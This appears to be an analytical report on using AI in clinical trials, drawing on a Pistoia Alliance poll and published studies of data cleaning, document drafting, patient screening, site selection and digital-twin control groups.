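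The results also show that each of the five barriers had supporters, so a regulator who had assumed that only the rules held companies back would have had reason to reconsider. The largest gaps also support some conclusions about trial professionals generally. Site selection could be their most popular answer to the first question only if the audience was very unrepresentative.

The Alliance can reasonably use the poll to choose topics to discuss with its members, which is one of the uses Upton described. A drug company deciding whether to spend money on connecting its databases or on regulatory advice should not base the decision on a 2.3-point gap. If the Alliance repeats the poll at the 2027 Congress, a change of a few points could simply mean that different people came. The comparison would be far more useful if the Alliance published the number of votes and added one question asking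 respondents what kind of organisation they work for.

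## AI for cleaning trial data and preparing regulatory documents

In the Pistoia Alliance poll, 48.3% of respondents expected AI to have its greatest impact on cleaning and analysing data and generating insights, while 15.6% chose preparing regulatory submissions. *Clinical Trials Face Persistent Challenges and New Opportunities*, a report by the consultancy Bain, describes a similar consensus that AI will disrupt data management and cleaning the most.

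In the Alliance's April poll, 54% of respondents chose regulatory teams as AI's main beneficiaries, more than chose any other group (PharmiWeb, 2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the April question covered the present across all of research and development, while the May question was about clinical development over the next three to five years. A company whose regulatory writers already use AI every day might well expect the next big gain to come elsewhere.

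### From the clinic to a locked database

Suppose a participant in the heart failure trial comes in for a check-up. A nurse measures their blood pressure, asks about side effects and types the results into an electronic form. When the nurse saves the form, the software applies *edit checks*, which are fixed rules such as "the visit can't be earlier than the date of consent". An entry that breaks a rule triggers a data query on the screen, and the nurse can often resolve it in seconds.

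Some errors don't break any rule, so people have to look for them. The protocol for a trial of diabetes treatment in pregnancy, *A multi-centered trial investigating gestational treatment with ursodeoxycholic acid compared to metformin*, describes a typical routine. The trial manager, the lead research midwife and a research associate review the data and send further queries. Site staff reply and correct the form where necessary. Once the trial team has declared a form clean and locked it, the site's principal investigator signs it.

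The database keeps an *audit trail*, an automatic record of every change, including the old value, the new value, the time and the person responsible. The site makes any corrections, because it has the patient's notes. Once all the forms are clean, the sponsor locks the database.

*Feasibility assessment of an EHR-integrated research platform for prospective data collection* reports that a sponsor's staff manually opened 5,617 queries in a study at community cancer practices. The median query took 5.1 days to resolve, and about a fifth took more than two weeks. About 71% of the queries concerned data that were initially missing. A simple rule is enough to detect missing data, and AI can't supply a blood test result if nobody took the sample.

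### Where AI comes in

Anomaly detection looks for entries that satisfy the rules but don't fit the pattern of the other data. A participant's weight might fall by 15 kg in a fortnight with both readings inside the permitted range, or nearly every blood pressure reading from one hospital might end in zero. A statistical model can flag both, but it can't determine whether an unusual value is wrong. Platelet counts often drop after chemotherapy, for example, so a sudden fall may be what a doctor would expect.

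Software can also help with medical coding, assigning a standard term to what the trial site wrote. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, which covers the FDA's work on side effects, gives the examples "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking". Coders record all three as "Pain in hip", a term from MedDRA, the standard dictionary for medicines regulation. Splitting the cases among several terms could make a common side effect look like several rare ones.

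In *CTG-DB* (2026), researchers tried to match the names of medical conditions on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, to MedDRA terms by spelling. Exact matching coded 10.5% of the distinct names and approximate matching another 43.8%, which left almost half without a code. A language model can often match phrases that mean the same thing but share no words, though a human coder still needs to approve the doubtful matches.

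Language models can also compare free text with the rest of a patient's record. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025) gives the example of a site that describes "severe nausea requiring hospitalization" but codes the severity as mild. An ordinary edit check would accept both entries, but a language model can detect the mismatch and draft a query to the site. The software company Saama advertises that its product cuts the time to produce a query from about 30 minutes to 3, with a reviewer confirming, editing or rejecting the text.

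The poll's answer also included data analysis, where mistakes can do more damage. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* describes a model that processed 1,046 short accounts of phone calls with trial patients and made a preliminary assessment of whether the patient had died, been hospitalised or taken certain medication. It did better than human adjudicators in the researchers' comparison, but trials often compare deaths and hospital stays, so an error could directly change a trial's result.

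In all these uses, a person can decide whether to raise a query about a flag, and the investigator still signs for the site's data. However, Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) summarises a meeting of experts who thought people couldn't review every AI output at scale. They suggested having people review the riskiest and most uncertain outputs, possibly with other AI agents monitoring the rest.

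### The false-alarm problem

Most entries in a trial database are correct, so even a fairly accurate error detector can flag far more correct entries than wrong ones. For example, if 1% of 100,000 entries are wrong, a detector that flags 90% of the wrong entries (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the correct ones alone (its specificity) would flag 900 errors and 4,950 correct entries. Only about 15% of its 5,850 flags would be right.

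The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of entries that are wrong, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. The table applies the same detector to databases with different error rates.

| Entries that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct entries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
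| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.47% | 423 | 4,977 | 8% |
| 0.18% | 162 | 4,991 | 3% |

The last two rates come from a real cancer trial. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that quality control found errors in 0.47% of the trial's key data points and 0.18% of the supporting ones. An AI tool that runs after the edit checks may face similarly low rates, because those checks have already caught the obvious mistakes. But 30 of the 36 errors in the key data concerned the reporting of serious adverse events, equal to about 5% of those events. If the sponsor used the detector only on records with an error rate that high, about half of the flags would be right.

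A figure very close to the 15% has been found in practice. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a tool for finding side effects in cancer patients' records. It had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. The reviewers recommended using such output to decide which records a person should look at first.

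The workload depends largely on who receives the flags. At five minutes each, a data manager would need nearly 490 hours to check all 5,850, and would spend over 410 of those hours on correct entries. That's still much less work than reading all 100,000 entries. If the sponsor instead sent every flag straight to the sites, nurses and doctors would have to answer 4,950 queries about correct entries. Purri and colleagues cite a cost of $28 to $225 per query, so these false alarms would cost between about $139,000 and $1.1 million.

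The sponsor could make the detector more selective, but it would then miss more errors. With 99% specificity and 70% sensitivity, it would raise 1,690 flags, 41% of them correct, and miss 300 errors instead of 100. Human reviewers aren't very selective either. In earlier research cited by Purri and colleagues, about half of medical reviewers' queries led to no change in the data.

### How much time AI saves in data cleaning

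Purri and colleagues tested Octozi, a data-cleaning tool made by their employer. Ten experienced reviewers looked for errors in synthetic records of cancer patients, for 30 minutes with spreadsheets and then for 30 minutes with Octozi. The average number of items they judged correctly rose from 3.4 to 20.5, and the share they got wrong fell from 54.7% to 8.5%.

All the reviewers used the spreadsheets first and trained on a dataset with known errors before the second session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The bigger problem is how common the errors were. The company had planted them in 10% of the data points, and its published percentages imply that 108 of the 224 items judged with Octozi contained a real one. The reviewers caught 96 of these and wrongly flagged 7 of the 116 clean items, so 93% of their flags were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity but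 an error rate of 1%, about 13% of their flags would have been right.

A randomised study, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, found a smaller gain. Seventeen research staff recorded side effects from clinical notes both with and without AI help. With AI, the median time per note fell 43.5%, from 428 seconds to 242, and accuracy improved. At that rate, a person could get through about 1.8 times as many notes in a day, compared with the sixfold increase in the Octozi test.

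AI can also help with the original data entry. *Real-World Application of an AI-Assisted Digital Workflow for Clinical Observational Data Collection* reports a pilot in Indian dermatology training programmes, where the time per record fell from 24.4 minutes to 7.5 and the share of fields with errors fell from 8.5% to 2.4%. The pilot replaced writing records on paper and typing them up afterwards, so a trial site that already uses electronic forms has much less to gain.

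Even if AI makes data cleaning much faster, it may do little to improve a trial's results. *Risk-based Clinical Data Management* (Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues, 2025), a draft chapter of the data managers' professional guidelines, cites research on how often the usual checks change the data. Comparing entries with patients' notes led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data, and automatic queries led to corrections in 0.9% to 1.4%. The chapter doesn't conclude that sponsors should drop these checks, because a low average can hide a site with serious problems. It recommends concentrating on errors that could endanger participants or make the results unreliable. A sponsor that ignores this advice could end up using AI to resolve unnecessary queries faster.

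### Drafting and checking trial documents

Once the database is locked, the sponsor needs a clinical study report, which explains how the investigators ran the trial and what they found. Statisticians first produce tables, figures and listings from the data. A medical writer takes the trial's design from the protocol and the statistical plan, then describes the results in prose. Someone else checks the numbers in the text against the source tables. The sponsor's doctors and statisticians review the report before a named person approves it.

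AI can write much of the first draft. ICON's *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* (2026) describes how the company, a large CRO, does this. Its software takes the objectives, endpoints and methods from the source documents and turns the statistical output into descriptive text. Writers guide the drafting, check the interpretations and revise the result.

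A protocol goes through similar steps, but there are no results to report yet. The writer works from earlier studies, the sponsor's template and any advice from regulators, and has to keep the document consistent. If the text puts a blood test in week 8 but the visit schedule puts it in week 12, some sites will test in the wrong week and the sponsor may have to amend the protocol. The sponsor's experts approve the protocol before it goes to the regulator and the ethics committee.

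In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 research coordinators completed 97 tasks in which they extracted details such as the schedule of events from trial protocols. They were faster when they corrected a spreadsheet that AI had already filled in than when they started with an empty one.

Claimed savings on study reports range from 10% to 90%. The 90% figure is for producing a draft and comes from a company announcement on BioSpace, *New medical writing service provider QInscribe reduces the time*. Timothy Martin of the software company Yseop told Drug Discovery and Development that drafting savings are typically around 30%, and 50% to 70% in some cases. For *New Insights On the Impact of AI-Enabled Solutions*, Getz (2025) surveyed 302 people at 79 drug companies and CROs in 2024. They reported average savings of about 10% on writing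 study reports and 63% on gathering and organising submission documents. Only four of the survey's 36 examples of AI use concerned submissions, so both averages probably rest on very few cases.

Much of the gap could come from what each figure includes. Getz's survey counted the time people spent reviewing the AI's work. Suppose a report takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on the first draft and 60 on checking and revision. Cutting the drafting time by 90% saves 36 hours, but if the AI's draft needs 26 extra hours of checking, the overall saving is only 10%. Yseop (2026) makes the same point about its own industry, arguing that AI only moves the burden to a later stage if writers have to verify every claim and fix inconsistencies.

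Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, examined the quality of AI drafts. They work for Takeda, a drug company, and Weave, which makes the software they tested. The software drafted summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two of Takeda's past applications to begin testing a drug in people, taking 3.7 hours for one set and 2.6 for the other. Writers estimated that each set would have taken about 100 hours by hand, but nobody had timed the manual work, and the AI figures don't include editing.

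An experienced regulatory writer gave the drafts 70% and 78% of the maximum score. The drafts were three to five times too long and sometimes got facts wrong, for example by confusing 7 hours with 11 or an increase with a decrease. Thirty-five percent of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design.

Eser and colleagues nevertheless reported no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. One of their two examples of a critical error was omitting the mandatory analysis of the dose formulations, and every draft omitted it. The other was giving the wrong "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which researchers see no harm. The software assigned such levels to test-tube studies, where they don't apply. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which was already old when the study came out, so newer tools should make fewer mistakes like these.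 The errors still show why a sponsor shouldn't judge a draft by how quickly the software produced it.

AI can also help with the checking. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) tests a system in which a language model works out what each row of a table means and ordinary code does the arithmetic. If a table shows "30 (25%)" for a group of 150 participants, the code calculates 20% and reports the discrepancy.

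The researchers, who work at Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, planted 15 errors in the tables of each of ten simulated lung cancer trials. When the row labels used the expected wording, the code found every error without a language model. When the wording varied, exact matching found 53% of the errors and approximate matching found 59%. With the language model, the system found 149 of the 150. The rules covered every kind of error planted, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle other kinds. Seven biostatisticians who checked the tables by hand did worse, but they were asked to spend only 15 minutes, and encouraged to spend up to 45 minutes more.

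The experts at the Duke meeting classed document drafting as low risk. That seems reasonable if someone checks the draft against its sources, though checking makes the larger time savings that vendors advertise harder to achieve. Careless checking may also become easier to detect. In Schell's *CTTC Opens With A Reality Check On AI*, Johannes Streffer of the drug company Lundbeck calls AI drafting an obvious opportunity, but points out that regulators and auditors are starting to use AI too and will examine submissions more closely.

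### Are these the natural first uses?

Upton called the three data jobs natural early uses because they are high-volume, repetitive and already digital, and because their benefits are easier to measure. This explanation fits data cleaning best, since a large trial produces thousands of queries and the entries are already in a database. But edit checks already handle the most repetitive part. Language models are more useful for the rest, such as noticing that a drug is the wrong treatment for the side effect recorded next to it, which takes some medical judgement. Generating insights isn't especially repetitive either.

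AI can flag a suspicious entry remotely, but if the correct value is in a hospital's files, someone at the hospital has to look it up. In the ICON6 trial, research associates spent 594 days visiting 63 sites to compare the database with patients' notes.

Accuracy is much harder to measure than speed. According to Upton and Proch, companies at the Congress presented "fewer data queries" as one of their measures of success. A sponsor could reduce queries just by switching the detector off, so it also needs to know how many errors the detector missed. In a real trial it can only estimate this, for example by checking a sample of entries against patients' notes.

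Upton's reasons would apply almost as well to regulatory documents, which are long, repetitive, digital and easy to time. Yet the documents got only about a third as many votes. This may be partly because the Alliance combined three data jobs in one answer. Existing investment may also explain some of the difference, since companies in Getz's survey had spent an average of $3.2 million on AI for data quality and cleaning, more than on any other use.

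Another advantage of data cleaning, which Upton didn't mention, is that a false alarm is easy to undo. The site's original entry stays in the database until someone changes it, so a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes of a person's time. This advantage disappears if the sponsor lets an AI agent make the corrections itself.

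## AI for finding patients, choosing sites and modelling control groups

Many trials struggle to find enough participants. Three of the poll's answers about AI's future impact relate to this problem: sourcing and engaging patients (22.2% of the vote), digital twins as controls (12.4%) and selecting investigator sites (1.6%). AI could help staff find patients who qualify, reduce the number of participants a trial needs, or help sponsors pick hospitals with many eligible patients.

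*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 30.1% of randomised trials stopped early, 36.7% of them because of poor recruitment. Poor recruitment therefore ended about one trial in nine. According to the Pistoia Alliance's results document, more drug programmes are now competing for the same sites and patients.

### Turning eligibility criteria into questions

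A trial protocol lists inclusion criteria, which every participant must meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which rules a person out. A database search can check a patient's age or latest blood test. Other facts, such as whether someone gets breathless on the stairs, may appear only in doctors' notes, which staff have to read. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 20 minutes per patient at one Texas centre.

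*Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a language model to do this reading. The researchers built it at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, for a study of two ways of getting heart failure patients onto the recommended drugs. They could reliably check ten of the study's 23 criteria using database fields, and they turned the other 13 into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had symptoms of heart failure.

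The average patient had 120 notes from the previous two years, which was too much text to send to GPT-4 for every question. The software cuts the notes into passages of up to about 750 words and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, finds the three passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and sends only those to GPT-4, which answers yes or no. With shorter passages, the tool sometimes found that a patient had taken a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs but missed the note that the patient had stopped taking it.

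An expert clinician reviewed the same patients without seeing the tool's answers. Against that review, RECTIFIER correctly identified 92.3% of eligible patients and 93.9% of ineligible ones, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the study's own staff. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a low estimate of what current models can do. The tool cost about 11 cents per patient to run, compared with an estimated $34.75 for conventional screening in a phase 3 trial (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026, *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*). The saving is smaller than that difference because someone still has to check the patients the tool selects.

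That check is much less tedious than reviewing flags in a trial database. The formula for false alarms in the previous section implies that 79% of RECTIFIER's selections would be right if 20% of patients qualify for the trial, but only 13% would be right if 1% qualify.

In Texas, Syed and colleagues tested a small model that ran on the centre's own computers, so patients' notes stayed on site. Of 149 patients, 11 were eligible for a trial in people with Alzheimer's disease and psychosis. The model found nine of them, while a member of staff who screened a shortlist of 55 found four. The model also selected three people it should have rejected. Two had a different form of dementia, and the third had a recent flare-up of heart trouble, which the protocol excluded on safety grounds. Staff who read the charts of selected patients can catch such errors before anyone calls the patient, but they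 are less likely to notice when the tool has rejected an eligible patient, because nobody normally rereads those charts.

### The Mass General Brigham trial

The hospital group then tested RECTIFIER in a randomised trial, which *JAMA* published as a research letter in February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients with possible heart failure to AI-assisted or manual screening. In the AI group, staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients the tool had judged eligible, while in the manual group they read the charts without the tool. Callers who didn't know which method had selected each patient then phoned eligible patients to invite them to join the study, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*.

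| Result | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Patients enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The main outcome was the time taken to confirm that a patient was eligible. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning that at any given moment eligible patients were being identified in the AI group at about 1.78 times the rate in the manual group. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

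Eligible patients were about equally likely to enrol whichever way the hospital had found them, as the last row of the table (calculated from the other two) shows. The AI group therefore enrolled more people mainly because the callers had more people to call. In both groups, more than nine in ten eligible patients had not enrolled by the end.

Unlu, the lead author, said AI could almost halve the time needed to complete enrolment. That would require a large supply of unread charts, because reading faster can't find more patients at a hospital that has already screened everyone with heart failure. The enrolment figures are also small, at 35 people against 19. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from just over 1 to about 3, so the true gain could be slight or very large.

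The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the people enrolled by the two methods, but with 54 people they could have detected only very large ones. The heart failure study compared ways of organising care, and patients may be less willing to join a trial of an experimental drug. Unlu and two senior colleagues had recently acquired shares in a company called AIwithCare.

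### When faster matching doesn't raise enrolment

A much larger trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston found no benefit (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, 2025). It randomised 20,707 patients whose tumours had been genetically sequenced. AI models read each new scan report and estimated whether the cancer was growing and whether the patient would soon change treatment. When both seemed likely for a patient in the intervention group, the system emailed the patient's doctor a list of trials that matched the tumour's mutations.

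Over 17 months, 2.20% of the intervention group enrolled in a treatment trial, compared with 2.03% of the control group. The shares who consented to join one were 2.96% and 2.59%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most patients never triggered an email, which would have diluted any effect, but enrollment was no higher in the intervention group even among the 2,127 patients whom the AI had identified as ready for a trial (18.1%, compared with 18.5% in the control group). Doctors who answered a survey about the emails agreed in 71% of cases that the patient was likely to need a new treatment soon, so the AI's timing doesn't seem to have been the problem.

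Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, take this result as evidence that matching is no longer the main bottleneck. They describe enrolment as a funnel in which someone has to identify the patient, a doctor has to raise the trial during an appointment, the patient has to consent, and the visits, scans and travel have to be manageable. They write that a consent discussion typically takes 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20.

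Their conclusion is too general, and they don't discuss the heart failure trial, in which better screening nearly doubled enrolment. The two hospitals had different bottlenecks. At Mass General Brigham, eligible patients' charts were going unread, and a team was ready to phone those patients. At Dana-Farber, the email went to a busy specialist who often knew about the trials already. Mazor and colleagues suggest that similar notices might help doctors at community hospitals more. A sponsor considering a matching tool should therefore first find out at what stage each site loses eligible patients.

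Newer studies have mostly measured the early stages of recruitment. Fang and colleagues tested TrialGPT 2.0, a system from the US National Institutes of Health that ranks the trials a patient might join. Two clinicians each assessed 100 cancer patients for nine trials, with AI help for half of the patients. This help cut the average decision time per patient by 55%, from 129.8 seconds to 58.4, excluding the time the clinicians spent reading about the patient. If that reading took five minutes, the overall saving would be about 17%.

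From February to July 2026, a panel of cancer specialists in Chicago also used the system on 27 real cases. Staff searched for trials in the usual way while TrialGPT 2.0 searched separately, and the panel chose from both lists. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21. Of the 54 recommendations, 37 came only from the AI, nine only from the staff and eight from both.

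The panel recommended only 45 of the AI's 339 suggestions. It judged another 282 to be trials the patient could join but shouldn't prioritise, for example because the patient was too frail for the treatment or a standard drug was a better choice. A tool that reports every trial a patient qualifies for could therefore give doctors a lot of extra reading. Fang and colleagues didn't measure how many patients consented or enrolled.

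AI doesn't always save time. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* describes a randomised evaluation using cancer patients' records. Staff with AI support were more accurate than staff alone, but not significantly faster. AI alone was less accurate than the staff. Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

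In one recent study, an AI platform at a retina practice increased the number of patients randomised by 37.5% and cut screen failures by 13%, according to Ophthalmology Times' *ASRS 2026* (2026). A screen failure is a person who agrees to take part but turns out not to qualify, so reducing these spares patients pointless tests and saves the site money.

AI can also help with consent. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review, describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised the consent forms of cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said they understood the trial better afterwards, but the model made mistakes when it went beyond the original text. People were also rating their own understanding, and a summary that left out a serious risk might still seem clear to them. Consent has a different purpose from recruitment, so a summary that helps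 patients understand the trial has worked even if they decline to enrol.

### Choosing sites

The sponsor chooses its sites before most of this screening begins. A bad choice is expensive because the sponsor has to sign a contract with each hospital, train the staff and supply the drug, even if the hospital enrols nobody.

Suppose the heart failure trial needs 600 participants and has 40 sites. If each site enrols one person a month, recruitment will take 15 months once all the sites are open. The sponsor could ask the investigators to estimate this rate, but an investigator who wants the trial has a reason to be optimistic. A statistical forecast can instead use each site's record in earlier trials, the number of suitable patients it treats, competing trials nearby and the time it usually takes to open.

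The forecast then needs updating as people enrol. A common method, the Poisson-gamma model, estimates a site's monthly rate as

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

where *k* is the number of people the site has enrolled in *t* months. The values *a* and *b* represent what the sponsor expected beforehand: *a*/*b* is the expected rate, and *b* is the number of months of real data that the expectation is worth. With *a* and *b* both set at 2, the sponsor starts from one person a month. A site that enrols nobody in four months drops to 2/6, or one person every three months. A site that enrols 12 people rises to 14/6, or 2.3 a month. This is below the three a month it has actually achieved, because a very good start is usually partly luck. Adding up the sites' rates gives a forecast for the whole trial, and simulating many possible futures gives a range of finishing dates.

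AI can improve the initial estimate of how many patients a hospital will enrol. A machine learning model can combine dozens of facts about the hospital, and a tool like RECTIFIER could count the patients in its records who meet the trial's criteria, which is better than asking the investigator to guess.

The published case for using AI to choose sites is less specific than the case for using it to screen patients. Aggarwal and Bhatt write that machine learning can predict recruitment problems before a trial starts, but none of the three studies in their table of evidence is about choosing sites. The experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting listed site optimisation among the low-risk uses that had already improved efficiency, though not at scale, but their summary gives no figures.

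Good evidence on whether AI chooses sites better than a sponsor's staff would be hard to collect. A sponsor can compare its forecasts with enrolment at the sites it opened, but it never learns how the rejected sites would have done. It could test the AI by opening a random selection of the hospitals on which the AI and staff disagreed. Enrolment speed also can't be the only measure of success, because a model that always favours the fastest sites may keep choosing the same large city hospitals, whose patients differ from those the drug is meant for.

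Only 1.6% of respondents chose site selection, and the poll can't show why. The question asked for the single greatest impact, so many people may have considered AI useful for choosing sites without putting it first. Some may have counted site selection as part of finding patients. Others may have thought that sponsors already had adequate data on sites, or that contracts and personal relationships mattered more than forecasts.

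### Digital twins alongside a control group

A sponsor that can't find 600 participants might try to run the trial with fewer. Respondents who chose the poll answer "Creation of digital twins/digital patient avatars as control" may have had either of two very different methods in mind. The sponsor can keep a randomised control group and use the twins' predictions to make the comparison more precise, or use the predictions in place of control patients.

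Suppose the heart failure trial measures how far participants can walk in six minutes. Some will walk 450 metres and others 200, mostly for reasons unrelated to the tablet, such as age and the condition of their heart. This variation makes the tablet's effect harder to see. To reduce it, the sponsor trains a model on control patients from earlier trials and fixes the model before the new trial begins. The model then uses each participant's measurements from before treatment to predict how far they would walk at the end without the tablet. Once the results are in, statisticians fit an equation:

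distance = constant + (effect × treatment) + (weight × prediction) + remaining error

Here treatment is 1 for people who took the tablet and 0 for the control group. This is a form of *covariate adjustment*, a standard technique that accounts for participants' characteristics at the start of a trial.

The gain depends on *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The predictions account for a share *r*² of the variance in outcomes, which leaves 1 − *r*². In a trial with *N* participants in two equal groups, the variance of the estimated effect falls from 4*σ*²/*N* to

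(1 − *r*²) × 4*σ*²/*N*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. The sponsor can therefore multiply the number of participants by 1 − *r*² and keep the same precision. With *r* = 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so a trial of 600 needs about 450.

| Correlation (*r*) | Factor (1 − *r*²) | Participants needed instead of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 576 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 504 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 450 |
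| 0.6 | 0.64 | 384 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 216 |

The advantage over simpler methods can be much smaller. If participants' walking distance at the start has a correlation of 0.4 with their distance at the end, adjusting for the starting distance alone reduces the trial to 504 participants. A digital twin with a correlation of 0.5 would then reduce it by another 54, rather than 150.

In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted PROCOVA, a version of this method developed by the company Unlearn. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) covers phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a distance or a test score, so it would not cover a heart failure trial that counted deaths. The agency agreed that sponsors could in principle use the method to run smaller trials, as long as they allowed for uncertainty in their assumptions and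 still had enough participants to assess safety.

The EMA did not endorse any procedure for building the prediction model, and it expects sponsors to justify the method's advantage over simpler adjustment. It also warned about overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in old data and so predicts less accurately for new patients. Sponsors can allow for this by reducing the correlation they assume. If the heart failure sponsor multiplied its assumed correlation of 0.5 by 0.9, it would need about 479 participants. If it had built and tested the model on the same data, it would multiply by 0.5 instead, following a rule of thumb in the opinion, and would need about 563.

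The practical examples in Unlearn's application came from a reanalysis of an Alzheimer's trial and had correlations of around 0.4, although the theoretical sections covered values up to 0.8. The reanalysis left out patients who had dropped out, which the EMA said would be unacceptable in a real submission.

In a post about the FDA's comments, Unlearn argued that the method should also be acceptable in the US because it is a special case of a technique regulators already allow. The FDA published general guidance on covariate adjustment in May 2023, which a presentation at EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, cites alongside the EMA opinion. More European advice may follow, since the EMA's methodology working party planned a question-and-answer document for 2026 on baseline and "synthetic" covariates, according to an EFSPI working group's charter.

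### Digital twins instead of a control group

Replacing the control group would reduce the number of participants much further, and nobody would have to take a placebo. But it would remove the protection of randomisation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference at the end is due to either the treatment or chance.

If a model predicts walking distances 10 metres too low, the error in a randomised trial is the same in both groups and cancels out when statisticians compare them. A poor model makes the trial less precise than the sponsor hoped, but it doesn't make a useless tablet look effective. Without a control group, the sponsor compares the treated patients directly with the predictions, so the 10-metre error looks like a benefit of the tablet.

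Inaccurate predictions can make an ineffective treatment look effective. Suppose 300 people take a tablet that does nothing, and their actual distances vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 80 metres. With accurate predictions, the tablet would look significantly better than no treatment about 2.5% of the time. With predictions that are 10 metres too low, it would do so about 58% of the time. Enrolling 1,200 people would raise the figure to 99%, because a larger trial reduces random error but not the error in the predictions.

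Errors like this can easily arise. The patients in the old data may have had worse standard care, or the staff who measured them may have given less encouragement during the walking test. People who volunteer for a new trial may be fitter than their records suggest. The sponsor can adjust for differences it has measured, but it can't be sure there are no others.

As a compromise, the sponsor can randomise a smaller control group and supplement it with data from past patients. The sponsor can then check the past data against the randomised controls, but some of the risk remains. In its summary in the EMA opinion, Unlearn acknowledges that these methods generally make it easier to detect an effect but "cannot strictly control" the rate of false positives.

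The experts at the Duke meeting classed digital twins and synthetic control arms, which are control groups built from existing data, as higher risk than patient screening and recommended them only in carefully defined settings. The expected effect size is one way to define such a setting. If nearly everyone with a rare disease dies within a year and most treated patients are alive after three, a modest error in the predictions can't explain the difference. If a heart failure tablet is expected to add 20 metres to a six-minute walk, an error of 10 metres could account for half the apparent benefit.

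## Trust, system integration, data quality and skills as barriers

Almost four in five respondents to the Pistoia Alliance poll chose a barrier other than regulation. Trust in AI-generated insights was the most common choice (29.6%), followed by integration with existing systems (23.0%), "quality and availability", presumably of data (16.5%), and lack of internal skills (10.3%). These barriers overlap, since poor data and badly connected systems also give people reason to distrust a tool.

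### What trust in AI output involves

Trust in an AI tool depends on at least four things: how often its output is right (accuracy), whether people can tell why it produced that output (explainability), whether they can find the record behind the output (traceability), and whether users know when the tool is likely to fail. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose the heart failure trial counts hospital stays caused by heart failure. A language model reads the notes on 200 stays and labels each one "heart failure" or "another cause". Doctors who review the same stays agree with the model on 190 of them, so its accuracy is 95%. But all ten errors are among the 40 stays of participants who also have chronic lung disease, which causes similar breathlessness, so the model's accuracy for those stays is only 75%.

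If the sponsor knows about this weakness, its doctors can review just those 40 stays in future. With only the overall figure, it has to review every stay or accept that about one in 20 will be wrong. A confidence score might not help, even if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. A model that gave 95% for all 200 stays would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the doctors couldn't use the score to identify the patients with lung disease.

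The model's answer can also be wrong even when its source can be traced. For one hospital stay, the model correctly quotes an admission note that reads "breathless, probable heart failure", but the discharge letter four days later gives the cause as pneumonia. The quotation is still useful because a doctor can open the file, see the date of the note and look for a later diagnosis.

A simple points system would be much easier to explain than the model, but it would probably make more mistakes. It might give two points for swollen ankles and two for fluid on the lungs, and count four points as heart failure. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer.

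The Alliance has some evidence that traceability is a problem. At its Boston conference, attended by more than 170 people, the Pistoia Alliance (2025) found that 27% of respondents either didn't know what scientific content their organisation's AI systems used or said the systems used only titles and abstracts. The release's headline describes all of them as not knowing. Relying on abstracts is a different problem, since a company can know which abstracts its tool uses and still miss a side effect that appears only in the full paper.

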